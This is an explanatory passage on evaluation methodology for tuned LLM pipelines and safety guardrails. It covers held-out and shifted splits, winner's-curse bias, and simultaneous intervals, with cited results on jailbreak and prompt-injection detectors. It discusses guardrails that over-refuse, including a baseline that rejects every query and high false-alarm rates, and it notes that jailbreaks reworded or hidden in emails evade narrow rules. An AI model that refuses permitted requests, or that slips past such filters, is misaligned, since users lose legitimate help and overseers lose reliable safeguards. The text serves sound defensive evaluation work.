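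Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, split their data this way. They studied language models that check AI-written clinical notes against consultation transcripts, and they built pairs of notes in which one note had a planted error. Some pairs removed the same fact from the same note in two different ways, so a random split of pairs could have put near-copies on both sides. They therefore split by consultation. In their main prompt search, they used 65 consultations both to learn from and to decide which changes to accept. They had set aside another 47 consultations, with 151 pairs, before that search began. They excluded from the evaluation 22 further consultations that they had used in an earlier exploratory search.

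Splitting by consultation also affects the standard error, because pairs from one consultation tend to succeed or fail together. The 47 consultations contain an average of about 3.2 pairs each. If results within a consultation have a correlation of 0.3, the 151 pairs give about as much precision as 91 independent pairs.

A clean split does not help a team that measures the wrong thing. Fox and colleagues report that rewording the instructions, voting and optimising prompts with GEPA mostly changed how readily the judge flagged a note, without making it usefully better at finding omissions. A team that looked only at detection could see a higher rate on held-out notes and miss the matching rise in false alarms. One GEPA prompt did help, by telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. With this prompt, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of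 clean notes, compared with 24.6% and 2.7% for a pipeline that Fox and colleagues designed by hand, so neither method dominates the other. These figures cover the whole evaluation set, including the 65 consultations available to the main search, so the other 47 are the cleaner test of any prompt from that search.

### When the grader shares the candidate's luck

Held-out items do not correct a biased grader. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a related problem in decisions such as where to resettle a refugee. Nobody observes how the refugee would have fared in a different city, so researchers often fill in the missing outcome with a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues simulated a setting in which no assignment policy could beat random placement. Evaluating policies with a predictive model still produced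 estimated employment gains of around 60%.

Using a second model, trained on separate data, to evaluate a policy chosen with the first can still make the policy look better than it is. If both models make the same systematic errors, the search finds decisions that look good because of those errors, and the second model overrates them too.

By analogy, a language model that grades refusals could fail in the same way, though Bastani and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the incumbent and a candidate each refuse 10% of legitimate requests. With the grader from the earlier example, the incumbent's measured rate would be 13.5%. If the grader detects only half of the candidate's refusals because they are more politely worded, the candidate's measured rate will be 9.5%, and it will appear 4 points better however many held-out prompts the team uses. Unlike the refugee researchers, the team has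 the responses it needs, so it can use human labels to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each pipeline.

### The average result of a tuning procedure

A company that tunes a new pipeline every month may care less about one configuration than about its tuning method. It then needs to estimate how well the configurations its tuner returns score on new items, averaged over fresh tuning data and the tuner's random choices. A single search provides only one sample of that score, however carefully it is audited. If results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 4 points, averaging ten searches gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 points, plus the error from the held-out items.

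Because repeated searches are expensive, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that needs only one. It estimates the performance of a rule for choosing among the candidates that the search has already found:

1. After the search ends, the team freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on a separate pool of items.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
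3. It uses the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, then takes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
4. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

The weights come from the softmax function. If candidate k has score s_k on the scoring half,

weight of k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The weighted average equals the expected score of a team that picks a candidate at random with these probabilities.

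To get an interval, SIREN first calculates each item's contribution to the estimate. An item affects the estimate through the held-out scores in some splits and through the weights in others, and SIREN counts both effects. It then multiplies each item's deviation from the average contribution by a random normal number, adds up the results, and repeats this 2,000 times to estimate the sampling error. Because it uses the same random numbers for every model and tuning budget, it can also give intervals that hold for all of them at once. In simulations, ignoring the effect through the weights lowered the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to as low as 91.7%. With both effects included, coverage was between 94.3% and 95.3%.

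Another simulation used 50 equally good candidates and 500 items. The highest score overstated its candidate's true performance by 4.3 points on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it 94.4% of the time.

### What SIREN's weights represent

Zhang and colleagues then applied SIREN to mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The two subjects, 11 models, two tuners and four budgets gave 176 combinations. SIREN's estimates were off by 0.24 points on average, compared with 1.85 points for the highest score on the shortlist. SIREN also correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default configuration in 167 cases, against 109 for the highest score.

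However, this comparison used the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule as the reference value. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own selection rule's performance, the average errors were 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the highest score, and both got 165 directions right. This second comparison treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it can't show how far the winner's score would fall on new questions. The simulation with 50 equal candidates is better evidence that SIREN removes optimism.

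The two rules differ because the MMLU-Pro experiments set τ to 1. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so at this temperature no candidate can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. In practice the weights are nearly equal. For example, if a shortlist has nine candidates with 30% accuracy and one with 40%, measured without error, the best candidate has only about 1.1 times the weight of each of the others.

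| Temperature | Weight on the best candidate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 31.1% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 32.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 40.0% |

With τ = 1, the estimate is close to 31%, the plain average of the shortlist, but a team that deploys the best candidate would get 40%.

This difference can reverse a decision. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Yi-1.5 on mathematics with DSPy and the smallest budget, the best candidate scored 19.6%, the same as the default. Picking the winner on half the data and scoring it on the other half, over ten splits, also gave 19.6%, so there is little sign that the winner was lucky. SIREN's estimate was 16.2%, which would suggest that tuning had made the model worse. Tuning had produced some bad candidates, but the team would not have deployed them.

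A lower temperature would bring the rule closer to what teams do, but it could make SIREN's intervals less reliable, because they rely on the weights changing smoothly. In a simulation where candidates were nearly tied, intervals for a rule that always picks the winner had coverage of only 89.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared one SIREN estimate with repeated searches. They drew five samples of law questions for tuning and ran the tuner twice on each. For one of these ten searches, picked in advance, the weighted rule scored 0.47 points lower on a separate set of questions than the average of the configurations that all ten returned. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.98 to 1.89, so they could not establish that the two scores were within their preset margin of 1 point. In a separate cross-validation with 20 complete searches, the weighted rule scored 0.35 points below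 the returned configurations. The choice of rule seems to have mattered little on these law questions.

When a safety pipeline's configurations are weighted almost equally, the average could hide a high rate of harmful compliance in the one the team wants to deploy. If that configuration answers 20% of harmful requests and nine others each answer 1%, the equal-weight average is 2.9%. The team should set the selection rule to match its actual choice, and report harmful compliance for the chosen configuration separately.

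### Scoring a whole front again

A configuration on the observed front can be dominated on new data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Mind the Gap* while tuning machine learning models on a dataset of German loan applicants. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The two objectives were precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases found).

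A selected front can fail on held-out data in two ways. Some members may become dominated, or all of them may stay non-dominated but change order along the front, so that the configuration a team chose for being cautious is now the permissive one.

Feurer and colleagues argue that dropping the members dominated on the test data and reporting the new front overstates the quality of the search, because a user who relied on the original scores could have deployed one of the dropped members. It also rewards a search for returning as many candidates as possible and letting the test data choose among them.

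They propose two fronts instead, both made from the original members and their test scores. The optimistic front contains the members that no other member dominates, and the pessimistic front contains the members that dominate no other member. For each front, they calculate the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of the graph that the front dominates. The approximation gap is the difference between the two hypervolumes, and it is zero if every member is still non-dominated.

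The table shows their results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Settings tried | Area on selection data | Optimistic area on test data | Pessimistic area on test data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

Trying 500 settings instead of 200 improved the front on the selection data and the optimistic front on the test data. The pessimistic front on the test data got worse, and the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic fronts grew to about 10% of the optimistic area. The longer search could therefore have left a user better or worse off, depending on which member of the front they picked.

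Feurer and colleagues prefer one method to another only if its pessimistic area exceeds the other's optimistic area. By this rule, a linear model beat the random forest after 50 settings and lost to it after 200. They report no winner after 100, although the areas in their table favour the forest (0.597 against 0.580). These are single runs on one small dataset, so such reversals may be due to chance.

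The gap also can't distinguish a bad front from a noisy test. Suppose one pipeline is truly 2 points better on quality and another is truly 2 points better on false refusals. If they differ on 10% of items and the team has 400 held-out items per objective, one will appear to dominate the other about 18% of the time. Conversely, if six configurations were identical and had independent, continuous errors, an average of 2.45 would still be on a two-objective front after re-scoring, so staying on the front is weak evidence that a configuration belongs there.

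### Intervals that hold for the whole front

A team can avoid these problems by reporting every member of the front with an interval for each rate, but it then needs intervals that are likely to all be correct. Six configurations and two objectives require 12 intervals. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 46%.

If the errors are normal, a Bonferroni correction for 12 intervals raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 2.87. A false refusal rate of 10% on 400 requests has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so its interval widens from ±2.9 points to ±4.3. The team would need about 855 requests to narrow the interval back to ±2.9.

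Bonferroni is valid however the errors are related, but it makes intervals wider than necessary if the errors are strongly correlated, as they will be when similar pipelines answer the same requests. A bootstrap that redraws the same requests for all six pipelines measures this correlation. The multiplier then falls between 1.96, for identical errors, and about 2.86, for independent errors.

Wide intervals for the separate rates also make differences look less certain than they are. Two intervals of ±4.3 points overlap unless the rates are at least 8.6 points apart. The team can instead compare the pipelines directly on each request. If any two differ on 10% of requests, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 1.6 points. Testing all 15 pairs on both objectives takes 30 comparisons and a multiplier of 3.14, so a difference of about 5 points is enough to distinguish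 two pipelines. Comparing the six only with the incumbent takes 12 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 4.5 points.

The normal formula fails for harmful compliance rates near zero, where an exact bound is better. Adding harmful compliance as an objective brings the total to 18 bounds. A pipeline that answers none of 400 harmful requests then has an upper bound of about 1.5%, compared with 0.75% if it were the only pipeline and this were the only rate under test.

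### Choosing with the held-out scores

If the team re-scores the front and then deploys the configuration with the best held-out result, the held-out set becomes another selection set. Suppose all six configurations have a true false refusal rate of 10%, and their measurement errors on 400 requests are independent. The lowest of the six measured rates will average about 8.1%. This bias has the same cause as the bias from a long search over many candidates, but it is smaller.

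The team has several ways to deal with it:

- It can choose a configuration from the selection-set scores and use the held-out set only to measure that one.
- It can choose from the held-out scores and then measure the winner on a third set.
- It can choose from the held-out scores and report the simultaneous interval, which remains valid because it covers all six configurations, including whichever one wins.

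The last option needs no more data, but its wider interval may be too imprecise for a strict limit. A large enough third set gives a narrower interval for the winner. Splitting the existing 400 requests in half would not help much, because the standard error at a 10% rate would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

### Using the same held-out set repeatedly

Teams usually use a held-out set more than once. If a candidate fails, they revise it and test again, and each result can influence the next revision. The more they learn from each check, the sooner the set stops being a reliable test of new candidates.

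The team can choose a safe sample size by counting the candidates it might test. In the earlier test for certifying a 5% limit on false refusals, a candidate passes if it refuses none of n held-out requests. A candidate that breaks the limit has a chance below 0.95ⁿ of passing. If the team could test at most N different candidates across all possible results, the chance of ever passing a bad one is below N × 0.95ⁿ. The table shows how many requests are needed to keep this bound at or below 5%.

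| Use of the held-out set | Possible candidates | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 59 |
| Up to 20 checks, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 117 |
| Up to 20 checks, stopping at the third pass | 1,350 | 199 |
| 20 checks, with only pass or fail reported | About 1 million | 329 |
| 20 checks, with the number of refusals reported | Up to (n + 1)¹⁹, roughly | About 3,030 |

When the team stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was a failure, so the answers can lead it to at most 20 candidates. Reporting exact scores allows far more paths. If developers can see which requests failed, the number of paths grows faster than 0.95ⁿ shrinks, and no sample size is large enough for this argument to work. More refined arguments may need fewer requests, but the order of the rows shows why a team should keep held-out results as coarse as it can.

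Two methods from 2015 use this idea to let analysts consult a held-out set many times. Dwork and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, put a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each candidate, the program compares the selection-set score with the held-out score. If they agree to within a threshold with random noise added, it returns the selection-set score, and the analyst learns only that the two scores agreed. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with added noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data.

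This method assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from the relevant distribution and that nobody sees them except through the program. It also works poorly with a few hundred items. With 300 selection items, 400 held-out items and a true quality of 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.1 points even without overfitting. The threshold would have to be around 6 points to stop ordinary variation from using up the budget. If a candidate's selection score were 5 points too high, the program would then usually return that inflated score unchanged.

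Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* describes a public leaderboard for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries. The leaderboard changes only when an entry beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 2 percentage points, the best score can improve at most 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many entries people submit. From most submissions, contestants therefore learn only that the entry did not beat the previous best by the required step.

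The Ladder protects the best score on the leaderboard but does not give an accurate score for every entry. Its step also hides small gains, so a team using a 2-point step would miss a real reduction in harmful compliance from 2% to 1%. Because the Ladder tracks a single number, it would need a separate rule for what counts as an improvement when quality and refusals both rise. A team could run one of the acceptance tests described earlier on the held-out items and report only pass or fail.

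When measuring false refusals, most teams can avoid these complications by drawing a new sample of recent traffic for each check. Held-out harmful prompts are harder to replace, so a team should limit how often it uses them and record each check.

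## What an out-of-distribution split adds

A tuned pipeline can perform worse than expected on new requests for two reasons. The team may have chosen it partly because it scored well by chance on the selection set, or its advantage may be real but limited to requests like the ones in that set. A held-out set from the same distribution shows whether chance inflated the score. The team needs an out-of-distribution split, also called a shifted split, to test whether a real advantage carries over to other kinds of requests.

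### Selection loss and transfer loss

Suppose a candidate beats the incumbent on task quality by 8 points on the selection set, 5 points on the held-out set and 1 point on a shifted split. Then

selection loss = selection-set gain − held-out gain = 8 − 5 = 3 points,

transfer loss = held-out gain − shifted gain = 5 − 1 = 4 points.

The selection loss is the overstatement defined earlier. A team with no held-out set would see only that the gain fell from 8 points to 1, and could not tell how much of the 7-point drop was selection loss and how much was transfer loss. The difference matters because adding more selection items of the same kind reduces selection loss but does little for transfer loss, which calls for more varied requests or more general rules.

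Both formulas compare gains because shifted requests may be harder for every configuration. If the incumbent's quality falls from 80% to 70% and the candidate's from 85% to 71%, the candidate's score drops by 14 points, but its advantage over the incumbent shrinks by only 4, from 5 points to 1. A gain can also shrink because the incumbent already does almost perfectly on the shifted items, which leaves little room for improvement.

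The transfer loss, which is the difference between the gains on the two sets, has a larger standard error than either gain. If each set has 400 independent items, and the candidate and incumbent get different results on 10% of them, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each gain and 2.2 points for the transfer loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point transfer loss, the team would need nearly 1,000 items in each set.

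Each objective needs its own calculation. On held-out prompts, a new system prompt might reduce harmful compliance by 5 points and add 1 point of false refusals. On shifted prompts, it might reduce harmful compliance by only 1 point and add 4 points of false refusals. A team that accepted the first trade-off might well reject the second.

### Rules that fit one dataset's wording

Automatic prompt optimisers are prone to transfer loss because they write rules in response to particular failures. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) gives an example from an object-counting task, where a broad rule tells the model to list every item before counting and a narrow rule tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables. The paper points out that a prompt full of narrow rules may still do well on held-out samples from the same source while getting worse on related tasks.

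Their measure of the problem is a prompt's length in tokens multiplied by 1 minus the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope is how relevant it is across all inputs, from 0 to 1. They can't measure scope directly, so their optimiser uses a language model to judge whether each edit has narrowed the rules. On shifted versions of reasoning tasks, the optimiser improved accuracy by up to 11.8% over an earlier one, TextGrad. The experiments did not cover refusals.

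A safety pipeline might include a rule to refuse any request that asks the model to play a character without restrictions. If most jailbreaks in one collection open this way, the rule will work on both the selection set and held-out prompts from that collection. But it will miss attacks hidden in an email, and it may refuse a novelist's harmless request. The held-out set can't reveal these failures because its prompts are worded like those in the selection set.

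Filters can also depend on the source of a prompt. Fomin (2026) found this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. Ordinary cross-validation uses prompts from every dataset for both training and testing, whereas Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test trains the classifier on all but one dataset and scores it on the remaining one.

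He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from six of the same sources, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. The drop on unseen datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Some of this drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, since the best threshold varied widely between them. That variation would also be a problem for a team that has to set one threshold in advance.

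Eleven of the 17 datasets in the leave-one-out test contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 shortcuts from a related classifier barely changed its AUC, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

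### Building both sides of the split

A guardrail that refused everything would score perfectly on a shifted split with only harmful requests. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a study of guardrails for models that accept images and text, includes a baseline called QGuard that rejected every query, harmful or safe.

The legitimate requests in the split need to include both ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard whose harmless training examples all contained a word associated with harm. The guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chat prompts a risk score close to 1. Keeping false alarms down required a threshold of 0.9995, at which the guard caught only 40% of harmful requests, or 18% on external data. A test split made up entirely of dangerous-sounding requests would have hidden this fault in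 the training data.

On the harmful side, a team can learn more by changing the source and the category separately.

| | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories of harm | Ordinary held-out set | Shows dependence on wording and format |
| New categories of harm | Shows dependence on topic | Shows the combined effect |

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests new categories from a familiar source. It withheld risk topics from training and found that detection was comparable to full training in three of four cases. The test measured only whether the guardrail flagged unsafe prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would also have passed. A split can also vary legitimate requests, using new topics in familiar phrasing and familiar topics in new phrasing.

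A team could build the split in five steps:

1. Group the prompts by template or original request, as for a held-out set, and keep translations and paraphrases in the same group.
2. Search for near-duplicates between groups and merge any groups that share them. Fomin merged two of his datasets because they used identical system prompts.
3. Assign whole groups either to tuning or to the shifted split.
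4. Check that the harmful and legitimate requests come in similar formats. If every attack is a chat message and every legitimate request is an email, a filter can score well by recognising emails.
5. Have people label some responses from the shifted split to check the grader.

The last step matters because the grader may make different errors on new material. In the earlier example, the grader measured 13.5% when the true rate of false refusals was 10%. If its specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90 on the new sources, it would measure 18% for the same true rate, and the pipeline would seem to have gotten worse. A candidate that benefits from the grader's mistakes on held-out items may also benefit from them on shifted ones.

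### Guardrail models on unseen sources

Fomin's leave-one-out results show how much false alarms depend on the source. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of general instructions, but 17.4% of the emails in the Enron collection. Detection ranged from 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench to 98.9% of those in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on tool-using agents.

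He also ran existing guardrails on the same data. They may have been trained on some of these prompts, so only his own classifier was definitely tested on unseen sources.

| Detector | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
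| Fomin's classifier, threshold 0.5 | 69.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's classifier, threshold 0.9 | 64.7% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

None of the five dominates another. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts, which makes it unusable.

Across four wordings of the judge's prompt, detection of instructions hidden in other text ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording with 93% detection flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset, a problem that a team testing only on chat messages would have missed.

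Other evaluations report both kinds of error but use small benign sets. Two guardrails trained on the WildGuardMix dataset were tested on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words. Arbiter, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.80% of them. Its successor LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.00%, a difference of two prompts. On WildJailbreak, LR-Guard missed 3.30% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the 210 benign ones. The Allen Institute for AI created both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak is not fully independent of the training data.

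*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models on a new benchmark. PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of safe ones, while the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. *Safe responses matter* reports that its guardrail, OutGuard, kept both error rates below 10% on familiar data. OutGuard was less accurate and refused more safe requests on out-of-distribution data, but it still beat the baselines.

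A large drop on new prompts can have several causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails and found that one model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on public benchmarks. But the new prompts also used different kinds of attack, such as harmful requests presented as business or research tasks, so the test can't isolate the effect of a new source. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were benign, which is too few to show much about false refusals.

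Even a varied split is fixed in advance, so it does not represent opponents who adapt their attacks to the pipeline.

### How many independent prompts a source is worth

Results from one source tend to be correlated, like those for clinical notes from the same consultation. If each source supplies m prompts and two results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

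design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten sources of 50 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 500 prompts are as informative as about 46 independent ones (500/10.8). At a false refusal rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.4 points instead of the 1.3 points that the usual formula gives.

Adding more prompts from the same sources would hardly help. At this correlation, ten sources with 500 prompts each are worth about 50 independent prompts, which is the most that ten sources can provide. Fifty sources with ten prompts each are worth about 179 independent prompts, using no more prompts than the original split.

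Fomin's benign data give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The false alarm rates on his five all-benign sources were 0.4%, 2.0%, 4.9%, 7.6% and 17.4%. Their simple average is 6.5%, with a standard error of 3.0 points based on the spread between sources. The five sources contain almost 41,000 prompts, but about 67 independent prompts would give the same precision. The implied correlation between prompts from the same source is about 0.07, but five sources are too few to estimate it well.

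This calculation treats the sources as a sample of all the sources the pipeline might receive prompts from. If the team cares only about these particular sources, it can use the ordinary standard error. When the team compares two pipelines, the relevant correlation is the one among the per-prompt differences between them, which may be smaller because a difficult source can affect both pipelines equally. A bootstrap that redraws whole sources instead of individual prompts accounts for the correlation, but it is unreliable with only a handful of sources.

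### A deep-research agent tested on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from GEPA, a prompt optimiser, carried over to new topics. The agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. GEPA rewrote two system prompts, one for an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and one for a researcher, which does the searching.

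Each report received a reward between 0 and 1, with 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, the reward was a weighted sum of four citation scores: working links (weight 0.25), relevant sources (0.30), support for the claims (0.30) and correct numbering (0.15). Language models judged relevance and support, and also judged whether an answer was correct when simple text matching could not settle it.

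The split kept all questions about the same source article in the same set. It had 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 validation tasks on 12 other topics, and 500 test tasks on 254 further topics. GEPA produced six new candidates within its budget of 240 agent runs. The best one raised the validation reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. It raised the test reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Reward rose on 287 test tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66.

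| Run | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The test gain was clearly positive in all three runs, so some of what the optimiser added worked on new topics. It had added rules such as putting the answer first and checking that each cited page supports the claim. With all the memorised answers removed, the winning prompt kept 0.047 of its 0.083 gain on 100 test tasks, although that partial gain was not significant on its own. The full prompt also used about 32% more tokens per query.

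The kind of feedback also seemed to matter. When GEPA received only the total reward instead of separate comments on each part, the average gain over two runs was 0.040 on validation but −0.021 on 120 test tasks. Without test topics, a team would have seen only the validation gain and deployed a worse prompt.

### Whether noisy selection explains the smaller test gain

About half of the winning prompt's words were a list of training questions with their answers, so Lumer and colleagues tested whether memorisation had inflated the validation gain. When they ran the prompt on the same 24 training questions, its score rose by only 0.090, with no increase in correct answers. They conclude that the gap between validation and test came from choosing the best of several candidates on a small set with a noisy judge.

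The memorisation test supports that conclusion less than it seems to. The validation topics were also absent from training, so memorised training answers could not have raised the validation score, and ruling them out does not explain the gap.

The split is better evidence, because the validation and test tasks both cover unseen topics from the same news collection. If the topics were assigned at random, which the paper does not state, a prompt fixed in advance would have the same expected gain on both sets. The gap would then come only from selection loss and chance, not from transfer loss.

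The gap, which averaged 0.106 over the three runs, is also roughly the size that selection can produce. The reported effect size implies that the change in reward on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. Choosing the best of six equally good candidates with independent errors would inflate the gain by about 0.083 on average, and less if the candidates differed in quality or shared errors. Luck in the starting score may explain some of the remaining gap, because the original prompt scored 0.030 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks.

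The evidence for a noisy judge is weaker. Lumer and colleagues scored the winning prompt on the validation tasks again to analyse the parts of its reward. Those parts add up to 0.850, only 0.024 below the original score and still well above the test result. In a separate experiment, scoring everything three times did not shrink the gap. It was 0.049 with triple scoring and 0.043 with single scoring, though each figure is an average of just two runs.

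Most of the excess gain came from correct answers, which rose from 21 of 24 to all 24 on validation but only from 89.5% to 92.5% on 200 test tasks. Since a wrong answer scores 0, getting those three extra validation tasks right added about 0.1 to the average reward. The choice of tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than inconsistent judging. Both count as selection overfitting, but addressing the choice of tasks would take a larger validation set rather than repeated scoring.

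New questions on the 12 validation topics would have tested this directly. A gain near 0.20 would mean that the prompt happened to suit those topics, and a gain near 0.08 that it happened to suit those particular questions. The study's 96 new questions were on the training topics instead, and the gain there was 0.112. That is 0.033 more than the 0.079 gain on unseen topics. This difference estimates transfer loss, but its standard error is at least 0.036. The starting score on the new questions was also lower, at 0.593, which left more room to improve. The study therefore found a large selection loss and no clear transfer loss between topics. It did not test a change of source or question format.

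Two other weaknesses seem minor. The interval for the test gain treats tasks as independent, but with about two tasks per topic, a correlation of 0.2 between tasks on the same topic would widen it by only about 9%. The agent, the prompt writer and the judges were also all OpenAI models, which could favour prompts that suit tendencies those models share. Scores from an Anthropic model also showed a gain on 12 tasks (0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges), but 12 tasks are too few to rule out this bias.

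### Choosing configurations under a shift

A team with a shifted split can use it to choose between candidates or keep it for a final test. Researchers in image recognition have debated this for years. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing a model that has to work in a new domain, such as on sketches after training on photographs. For each of seven datasets, they hid one domain, trained on the others with 20 different settings, and chose a model by one of three methods:

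- Training-domain validation picks the model with the best score on unused images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average score on the hidden domains.
- The test-domain oracle picks the model with the best score on a sample from the hidden test domain.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training in the hidden domain. Colored MNIST is a set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains.

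| How the model was chosen | Average over seven datasets | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% |
| Test-domain oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real problem most closely, but it did worst. It trailed training-domain validation by 3.2 points, 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training. A safety team with three prompt sources would have the same difficulty.

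The oracle's advantage was small on average, but it could be large when the training data contained a misleading pattern. With invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore such patterns, models selected using the oracle averaged 70.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 51.8% for models selected using training-domain validation. Better models were therefore available, but validation on the training domains missed them. The final scores came from images that weren't used for selection, so the gap was not just luck on the selection images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still don't accept the oracle as a fair benchmark, because it uses the test domain, and they advise researchers to limit access to that domain.

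Later papers disagree about whether to use shifted data to select models. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models with high validation accuracy on familiar domains often did poorly in the test domain, and attributes this to misleading correlations. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore defends selecting on shifted data, and adds that labelling a few examples from the new domain is feasible. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) excludes shifted data from selection because it would leak information about the test, but acknowledges that familiar data may not be the best guide. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) alters familiar images to create an artificially shifted validation set, and reports better results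 when using it to choose methods.

The same arguments apply to prompts and filters, although these experiments did not test them. Suppose one finalist gains 5 points on held-out items and 1 point on shifted ones, while another gains 4 points on both. A team that compares them only on the held-out items will choose the first, which will probably do worse than the second when requests change. If the team reserves the shifted split for a final test, it discovers the problem only after choosing. If it then switches to the second finalist, it has used the reserved split for selection.

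On the other hand, if a configuration is chosen for its score on shifted data, that score will tend to be inflated. In Fomin's comparison of four models, he chose which layer of each model to read by its leave-one-out accuracy and then reported leave-one-out results for that layer, so those results may be slightly too high. Sources used for selection are also no longer new, so a configuration chosen because it works on eight of them may still fail on a ninth.

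A team can get both benefits by dividing its new sources into two groups.

| Split | Where the prompts come from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | Familiar sources | Propose and compare candidates |
| Held-out set | Familiar sources, unused prompts | Measure selection loss |
| Shifted validation | One group of new sources | Choose among finalists |
| Shifted test | Another group of new sources | Measure transfer after the choice |

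The two shifted splits must not share sources, templates or near-duplicates. If they shared a source, the final test would measure only how well the configuration handles new prompts from a source that had already influenced the choice. Mukherjee and Tanjim's search did not use their public benchmarks, so those benchmarks are a reserved test. Checking them repeatedly would weaken that test, as it would any held-out set.

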